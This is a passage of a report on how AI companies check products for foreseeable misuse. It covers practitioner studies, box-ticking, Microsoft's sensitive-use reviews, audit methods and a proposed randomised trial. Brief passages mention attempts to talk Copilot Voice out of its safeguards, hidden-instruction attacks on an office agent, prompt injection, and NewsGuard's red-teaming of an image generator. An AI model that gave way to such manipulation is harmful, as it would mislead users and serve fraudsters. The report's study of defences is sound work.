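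Part of this growth may reflect a change in who took part in the studies. Companies have created specialist jobs in responsible AI, so researchers can now recruit people who use these tools for a living. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They also thought AI ethics had become more important, but this doesn't show that their products had changed.

### Training, authority and time

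More than 120 of the 161 studies found that people doing this work often lack the training for it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A team checking for misuse could make the same mistake if it ran a standard set of dangerous requests, saw the model refuse them and concluded that the product was safe.

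More than 120 studies also found that companies put other AI development first. Employees have to test for harm on a schedule and budget set by product teams, and managers often resist if the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have even less time for this testing. Review boards could settle such disputes, but they are rare and often lack clear authority. The counts show how often researchers hear a complaint, not what share of companies have the problem.

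Employees who want more support for this work tend to argue that it protects the company's reputation, that customers want it or that the law will require it. In two studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Customer demand is less likely to help with preventing misuse, because the victims often aren't customers. When a fraudster buys voice-cloning software to fake a kidnapping, the family who gets the call isn't a customer, and the fraudster won't ask for better safeguards.

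The law is a more promising incentive. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that companies often write policies and create jobs because they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it. The European Union's duties on foreseeable misuse don't apply yet, but they may therefore already influence some companies.

More than 100 studies found that the available tools and guidelines were too general for everyday work. A survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines weren't tied to particular stages of development. Many tools also examine only a model's output, after the team has chosen the problem and the data. Farsight, which shows warnings where people write prompts, is one of the few designed for a particular stage. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a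 tool for a specific stage, industry or type of product.

### When a checklist becomes box-ticking

Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). They concluded that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and support employees who already wanted to raise concerns. But they warned that people could misuse checklists that didn't fit practitioners' needs, and that a company's culture could determine whether a checklist worked.

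In several studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, employees feared that their own processes were becoming box-ticking exercises, and they blamed a lack of time and staff. The same could happen with checks for misuse. A team that receives its checklist a week before launch could answer every question truthfully and still be unable to change the training data or remove an advertised feature. If the company requires only a completed form before launch, the team has little reason to do more.

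The law can reward companies for having a review procedure even when it changes nothing. American companies responded to anti-discrimination law by creating personnel procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of diligence even where the companies' practices had not changed. Deng, Balayn and colleagues worry that AI companies are starting to adopt procedures in the same way. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A voice-cloning company, for example, would have to explain why it accepts old recordings without the speaker's consent, rather than just report that it had considered fraud.

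### What two experiments leave unknown

Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. In three, they observed and questioned people as they worked. Only two included controlled experiments.

Interviews can show why employees ignore a checklist, but not what would have happened without it. A conscientious manager, for example, may be the reason a company both adopts a checklist and builds safer products. None of the findings show how many products changed because of a review, or whether those changes reduced misuse. The experiments on listing harms don't show this either, because their participants had no product to change.

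A large company could test whether review changes products at fairly low cost. When it introduces a new review, it could randomly choose which product teams start first, then compare what teams with and without the review launch and how often people misuse those products. The comparison would be imperfect because teams talk to each other and serious misuse may be too rare to compare, but it would still be much better evidence than another round of interviews.

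The evidence is thinnest where misuse could be most serious. Most of the studies concern older systems that predict or classify, not generative AI. Deng, Balayn and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, although Chinese companies such as Moonshot make some of the strongest models that anyone can download.

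### Why company researchers keep quiet

Many products begin as research, so a company's researchers could be the first to notice a possible misuse. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 researchers with experience at technology companies. It identifies four factors that affect whether such researchers consider harm: their relationship with product teams, company culture, misconceptions about harm, and a lack of procedures and support.

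Many of the researchers believed their work affected society only once a product team used it, and they often didn't know whether or how that would happen. One said non-disclosure agreements between teams kept such plans secret. Another said that after handing over the results, "you basically lose control". Several concluded that the product team should deal with any harm. One wanted to attend early product meetings to point out problems, which would be a simple remedy.

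Company culture discouraged some researchers from speaking up. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software had thought about how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but said nothing to avoid being a "buzz killer" when the manager was excited about the project. Another had become reluctant to raise harms with managers after layoffs of AI ethics researchers. Speaking up didn't always help. At one company, a team added face recognition to internal tools despite the research group's guidelines. The team could ignore the guidelines because it reported to a different manager.

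All but two participants confused harm to society with research ethics, such as protecting study participants' privacy. Others thought somebody else would stop any misuse. A computational biologist saw little reason to worry about biological weapons, because they are hard to build and the government would notice. This may be true of building a weapon, but somebody could use software to design one without attracting attention. The biologist did find possible accidental misuses when going through a list of questions with the interviewers.

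Few companies had a regular time or place to discuss harms. One researcher's team held several meetings about the benefits of its work and recorded the results, but discussed the harms only in spontaneous conversation. Sixteen of the 25 said they started thinking about a paper's impact statement only near the submission deadline.

The 25 interviewees were mostly Americans recruited through contacts and mailing lists, so the interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are. They show that a company can have people who recognise a misuse and still make its product decisions without hearing from them.

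### A template and a one-week trial

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan worked with the same researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment to develop a template for research projects. Its seventh version has 16 questions in four sections, which cover the project's background, its intended uses, its potential impact and plans for mitigation. The questions on harm cover intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Researchers decide which risks matter most and plan how to address them. If they can't carry out a mitigation, they write down how they will encourage someone else to do it.

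One expert said that assessments at the expert's organisation improved sharply after researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them.

Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company, most of them doctoral students, then tried the template for a week on their current projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it. Twelve said it had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the possible harms of their research. All 15 would recommend it to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again. Many found it too long, and one would complete it "if properly incentivized".

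The interns rated the template more useful for drafting an impact statement than for preparing mitigations, with averages of 4.40 and 3.67 on a five-point scale. In resubmitted conference papers, authors similarly changed the wording more often than the research.

Two interns described changes they intended to make. One was developing technology for blind people and had assumed it could do no harm. After finding some unintended consequences, the intern planned to update the system's design. The other planned to rethink how to frame and present the work. The trial ended with the interviews, so nobody knows whether either intern followed through. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan also chose not to analyse the completed templates, because doing so would have revealed unpublished research.

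The template may have had a limited effect because only four of the 15 projects were at an early stage. Full-time researchers may also respond differently. Some had declined to take part because they didn't have time or feared that rivals would learn about their ideas.

### How responsibility gets lost between companies

Researchers who leave misuse to the product team work for the same company as that team, but many AI products now combine a model from one company with data and software from others. The model's developer may not see how people use the final product, and the company selling it may not know how the developer trained the model. Cobbe and colleagues (2023), whose interviews Deng, Balayn and colleagues describe, call this limit on what each party can see an "accountability horizon".

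David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were beyond their power or ability to address, or weren't their responsibility. Because they built systems out of ready-made parts, they could see harm as a matter for whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

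The engineers are right that someone who writes a general component for processing sound can't predict every product that will contain it. But each party can usually change something, and a fraudster benefits if they all leave the problem to one another. If the voice-cloning company bought its model from a supplier and sold its application through hospitals, the supplier could decide how much audio the model needs, the company could check for the speaker's consent, and the hospitals could close accounts that patients no longer use.

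Open-source developers have further reasons for not acting. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed contributors to a project that makes deepfake software. The contributors cited "freedom zero", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also argued that technology is neutral and that somebody would build the software anyway.

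Freedom zero is a reason not to restrict what people do with a program, but it doesn't oblige anybody to write a particular feature. Contributors can leave out a feature that mainly helps people make sexual images without consent, and they can refuse to help a user who wants to make such images. Somebody else could add the feature, since the code is public, but they would need the skill and time.

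Widder, Nafus and colleagues found that open code made it easier to find harms caused by mistakes in the software, but did little to stop people from misusing software that worked. Outsiders can inspect the code for faults and suggest corrections, but they can't tell from it how someone is using the software in private.

### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews systems that meet any of the three triggers on the company's assessment form. Microsoft has published more about these reviews than most companies in the 161 studies, which appear only anonymously. Microsoft says the office has processed more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and that roughly a quarter of them arrived in the year to June 2026.

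More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for health care or life sciences. Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of cases in 2023, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and 77% in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

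Microsoft has described the outcomes of several reviews. The table lists two from its 2025 report and two from its 2026 report.

| Product | Main risks examined | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Voice, a spoken chatbot | Imitating a person's voice; users talking it out of its safeguards | Software blocks speech that differs too much from a fixed set of voices |
| Smart Impression, which drafts conclusions for radiology reports | Conclusions that don't match the radiologist's findings | The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft |
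| Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work | Hidden instructions in outside content; harmful output; inaccuracy | Users approve sensitive actions; the agent refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance |
| Copilot Health, which answers medical questions | Unreliable sources; missing details about the user | The product favours credible sources and asks follow-up questions |

Copilot Voice is the clearest example of protection against misuse, because its fixed voices should prevent a scammer from imitating someone's grandson. Copilot Cowork's refusal to assess employees could also stop an employer from misusing it. The other two outcomes mainly protect patients and users from errors.

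It is harder to tell how much the reviews contributed. For Smart Impression, Microsoft says the safeguards met requirements from the review team, which is fairly direct evidence. For Copilot Cowork, it doesn't say which safeguards the product team had already planned. Many designers would require approval before an agent sends an email, even without a review. Microsoft also reports that its tests of Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but gives no figures and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with.

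All four products reached users, so they can't show how often the office stops a product. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, but gives no number. In its description of the programme, Microsoft doesn't say how many cases it refused, delayed, changed or approved unchanged. A growing number of cases could mean that teams are reporting more diligently or that Microsoft is building more AI. The record also omits products that should have gone to review but didn't.

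An outside test of another Microsoft product gives better evidence about misuse. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sources, tried to make the image generator Microsoft Designer illustrate false stories about politics and elections. According to Microsoft's 2024 account, 12% of the 275 images contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its filters and retested prompts that had previously produced such content, and 3.6% of the resulting images were problematic.

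This is a measured change in a product after someone looked for misuse, which most of the 161 studies lack. But Microsoft ran the second test itself, using prompts it had already seen, and a determined propagandist would try new ones. If it repeated only the prompts that had failed, the two percentages are also calculated from different sets of prompts. Moonshot's comparison of its Kimi model with and without training on security material is similarly useful, but it also comes from the company itself.

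Companies can report their AI practices through the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Microsoft completed the framework's questionnaire in April 2025. The questions about identifying risks cover how a company classifies them, how it tests its systems and whether it consults outside experts. The answers could help readers compare procedures, but these questions don't cover how often a review changed a product.

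A single design decision, such as Google DeepMind's restriction on its AlphaFold 3 server, doesn't show how often review changes products, because it leaves out the other products the company changed or left alone. Companies could publish yearly totals of the products their reviewers stopped, delayed, changed and approved unchanged, without identifying the products.

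## How to judge whether a check was done properly

A manager, funder or auditor can't tell from the completed form alone whether the check affected the project. They also need the project's own records, such as its design documents, task list and release plan, to compare what the team meant to build before the check with what it built afterwards.

British organisations must assess risky uses of personal data before starting them, and the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, publishes what it expects a good assessment process to include. These expectations concern privacy, but most apply equally well to checks for misuse.

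### Five tests, in order

An auditor should first compare the date of the check with the dates on which the team chose its training data, settled its features and promised customers a form of release. The ICO expects an assessment to begin when the project starts and run alongside planning and development. The document's edit history is better evidence than the date on its cover, because a team can open a form in January and fill it in the week before launch. A late check can still be useful if the team was free to limit access or restrict release, but not if it could change only the manual. For software like the molecule generator, the record should also show a second session with a working version.

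Each scenario should name an actor, the access they need and a victim, all specific to this system. A scenario is too vague if it would still be true of another product, such as a spreadsheet.

Detailed written answers are weaker evidence of thought than they used to be, since a language model can write a dozen plausible misuse scenarios in a minute. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors meet with a team and ask, for example, why it made changes and which trade-offs it considered. The auditors would not count rehearsed or AI-generated answers as understanding. A manager could do a short version by asking an engineer which misuse worried the team most and which part of the design would stop it.

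The third test is whether each serious scenario leads to a mitigation that would interrupt it. Many assessments fail this test. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, examined 17 assessments of AI risks to infrastructure such as water and energy. The template for these assessments included attacks that use AI as a risk category. Sixteen listed mitigations, but none of the 17 fully matched mitigations to risks. Seven did so in part and ten not at all. One listed measures against attacks using AI without linking them to the attacks it had described.

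The agencies had only 90 days, and the template they followed didn't include the matching step. GAO also blames their failure to work out the level of each risk, which it defines as likelihood combined with impact. Working out the level seems less important for misuse, because a team can match a consent check to a telephone scam without knowing how common the scam will be. The Department of Homeland Security added a matching step in August 2024, but its guidance still didn't fully cover likelihood, and GAO listed its recommendation as open in February 2026.

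The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a useful exercise. Developers take a rule such as "users are not allowed to" carry out cyberattacks and rewrite it as a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. They then gather evidence that the safeguards work, preferably with outside help. A mitigation that exists only in the terms of use will not meet the rewritten requirement.

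Each mitigation also needs an owner and a deadline. The sample sign-off table in the ICO's *Step 7* has a space for both. The ICO wants the person responsible for an assessment to have enough authority to change the project, which is a good rule for mitigations too. For example, a junior researcher who can't alter the sign-up page shouldn't be the owner of a consent check.

Fourth, the auditor should look for something that the team changed, rejected or delayed, and follow it through the records. The ICO expects organisations to put the results of an assessment into their work plans and risk registers. Microsoft designed its template for developers to produce "backlog items", or entries in a team's to-do list. An auditor can pick one item and check that the team completed it, included the change in the released product and did not later reverse it. The auditor should also check the dates,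 since a safeguard that was already planned before the check is not a result of it. The auditor should also separate new wording from new methods, as Nishi and colleagues did with conference papers.

Finally, the record should state what would make the team repeat the check. Under Microsoft's 2022 rules, a more capable model with the same intended use could go months without review, until its yearly review was due. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers this case better, because departments must update their impact assessment after any significant modification to a system. People can disagree about what counts as "significant", so a team should write down events that somebody will notice. The voice-cloning company might repeat its check if its software began to need less than ten seconds of audio, or if the company opened accounts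 to people who aren't patients or decided to offer a downloadable version.

### Signs of an empty check

Some warning signs are visible on the form itself. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the table also lists what an auditor could request next.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Text copied from another form | The products are very similar | A list of the differences between them |
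| Harms that are true of any system | The team keeps the detailed steps in a restricted document | The full version |
| Mitigations that only warn users | The scenario is misapplication by people who mean well | Evidence that users read the warning and follow it |
| No recorded disagreement | The team was small and the risk was slight | Separate conversations with an engineer and the outside reviewer |

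Copied text is common in model cards, so it doesn't by itself show that a team was unusually careless. A warning might stop an employer who wrongly trusts a sleep-tracking wristband, but it won't stop someone intent on fraud.

People who seriously discuss whether to drop a popular feature will usually disagree, so a record without any dispute suggests that nobody proposed giving up anything important. A missing dispute is easy to overlook. The ICO (2018) tells organisations to record any difference of opinion with their data protection officer or with the people they consulted. Its sample sign-off table requires anyone who overrules the officer to explain why.

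Teams could learn to pass these tests too by staging a disagreement or making a token change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that overly rigid standards can turn into box-ticking that misses the actual risks. An auditor who varies the questions and follows one scenario in depth will be harder to fool than one who scores all five tests from the form.

### When "no design change" is the right answer

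A proper check can end without any change to the design. The product may give people who want to misuse it no new abilities, the design may already block the serious scenarios, or every available measure may hurt more people than it protects. If managers demanded a change from every check, teams would make trivial changes.

Suppose a team builds software that finds rust in photographs of bridges. The worst misuse the team can think of is a saboteur using the software to choose a bridge to attack. The team finds that public inspection reports already identify the weakest bridges in more detail, and an engineer from the highways authority agrees. The team considers limiting the software to approved inspectors, but small towns that can't afford inspectors would lose the most, so it leaves the design unchanged.

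The record should contain everything in that account: the scenario, the comparison with what a saboteur could already do, the change the team considered, the reason for rejecting it, and the name of the outsider who agreed. It should also include what would reverse the decision, such as the authority withdrawing its reports from public view. The ICO similarly expects organisations to document a decision that no full assessment is needed. "No risks identified" is a much weaker record, because a team could write it without having looked for any.

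A funder can learn little from one form that lists no design change. If 50 forms from projects on surveillance, voice cloning and cybersecurity all list none, the funder should suspect a problem with the process.

### Two instruments from January 2026

Two papers published in January 2026 present more formal methods for outside assessors, both covering far more than misuse. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of assurance from accounting, where it means examining how an organisation produces its records as well as the records themselves. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) describe an audit for AI projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability.

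| | Kim and colleagues | Züger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When assessors use it | Several times during development and use | After the system is in use |
| Main evidence | Interviews, data, code, models and documents | At least four interviews, with 218 questions in all, and documents |
| Scoring | Four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading" | 32 criteria on a five-step traffic-light scale |
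| Trials | Two systems | One internal test and two audits |

Kim and colleagues score process and outcomes separately, a distinction funders need. For risks and harms, the process score covers whether the team thought about them, and the outcome score covers whether concrete mitigations exist. A team that discussed misuse at length and then did nothing would therefore score high on process and low on outcomes.

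However, a product can pass as meeting baseline expectations even if nobody asked who might misuse it. A team must consider who might misuse the system to reach the third of the four process levels, but for the second it need only have tried to identify and mitigate one likely and serious harm, which could be bias. Under the rules for combining scores, a system at the second level throughout still gets the second-best overall rating. The examples of mitigations, even at the highest level, include a document telling users which uses are inappropriate. An assessor checking for misuse should require the third level on this row and should not accept such a document as sufficient.

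Two of the researchers tried the method on two tools. They did four interviews about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed real problems, such as building "something that no one was asking for", but the paper describes none that concerned misuse. The researchers did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either project, so the trials hardly tested the outcome scores.

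Six experts also commented on the method after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it was sound, but one could not imagine any employer volunteering for outside assurance, and another thought the method applied less well to general-purpose AI, where misuse is hardest to foresee.

Züger and colleagues interview an organisational lead and a technical lead, and sometimes users or people affected by the system. Interviewing both leads helps with a misuse check because an auditor can compare their accounts of why the design changed. But the method covers misuse only briefly. One criterion covers how a project reflects on harm and prevents it. Two others cover the "adverse use" of models and data, but apply only if the project shares them. Auditors can also ask, as an optional follow-up, whether others could adapt the system for mass surveillance.

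The researchers first tested the method on a project at their own institute, and had completed two more audits when they submitted the paper. They had to adapt some questions to each project, but they don't report how the audited projects scored or whether any changed. They plan to audit 15 projects and to describe the best and worst case for each criterion. Until those descriptions exist, two auditors could easily give the same project different colours.

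Other assessors have more experience. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports 13 assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026, with security and misuse as one of five risk categories. One of the assessed teams had carefully checked the accuracy of its system's answers but had no structured defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the AI system reads. Finding this weakness is useful, but it doesn't show that assessments make products safer.

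### A study that would measure the effect

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study lasting several years. For misuse checks, it could work as follows:

1. Several funders or companies recruit projects that have not yet chosen their data or release plans. Every team files a dated design plan.
2. Outside specialists write three serious misuse scenarios for each project and keep them sealed.
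3. The researchers randomly assign half the projects to a misuse check. The other half spend the same amount of time on an unrelated exercise, such as planning how to make their results reproducible.
4. A year later, judges who don't know which projects had the check compare each plan with what the team built. They decide whether any change would interrupt one of the sealed scenarios.

The main outcome would be the share of projects with at least one such change. The comparison group would show how many teams make these changes anyway, which neither the Stanford survey nor the ICLR study could establish. Because the specialists write scenarios for every project, teams in the misuse-check group would get no credit just for listing more harms. The judges would answer a yes-or-no question about a particular step, which should produce more agreement than the severity ratings in the Farsight experiment.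 Two judges should assess each project independently to test whether they do agree more.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison of this kind. The 235 participants used either a short card or a full impact assessment report to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Those with the card worked faster and wrote better emails. The study compared the quality of the finished emails, not just participants' opinions of the card, but an email is much easier to improve than a product.

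The study would need more projects to detect a smaller effect. If 10% of the comparison projects and 25% of the checked ones made a relevant change, it would need about 100 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the figures were 10% and 17%, it would need about 370 in each. A programme the size of Stanford's could not run the study quickly on its own.

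The researchers should keep abandoned projects in the count, since dropping a dangerous idea may be the most valuable result of a check. They should also have testers attempt harmless versions of the sealed scenarios on the finished systems, because a change that looks good in a design document may not stop any misuse. They should record how many legitimate users the new safeguards turn away, since the safeguards may mainly block patients.

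It would be wrong to withhold a check from a project that might help somebody kill many people, so an initial screening should send those projects straight to review, outside the experiment. The study would therefore measure the check's effect on fraud, harassment and surveillance, but not on the most severe misuse.
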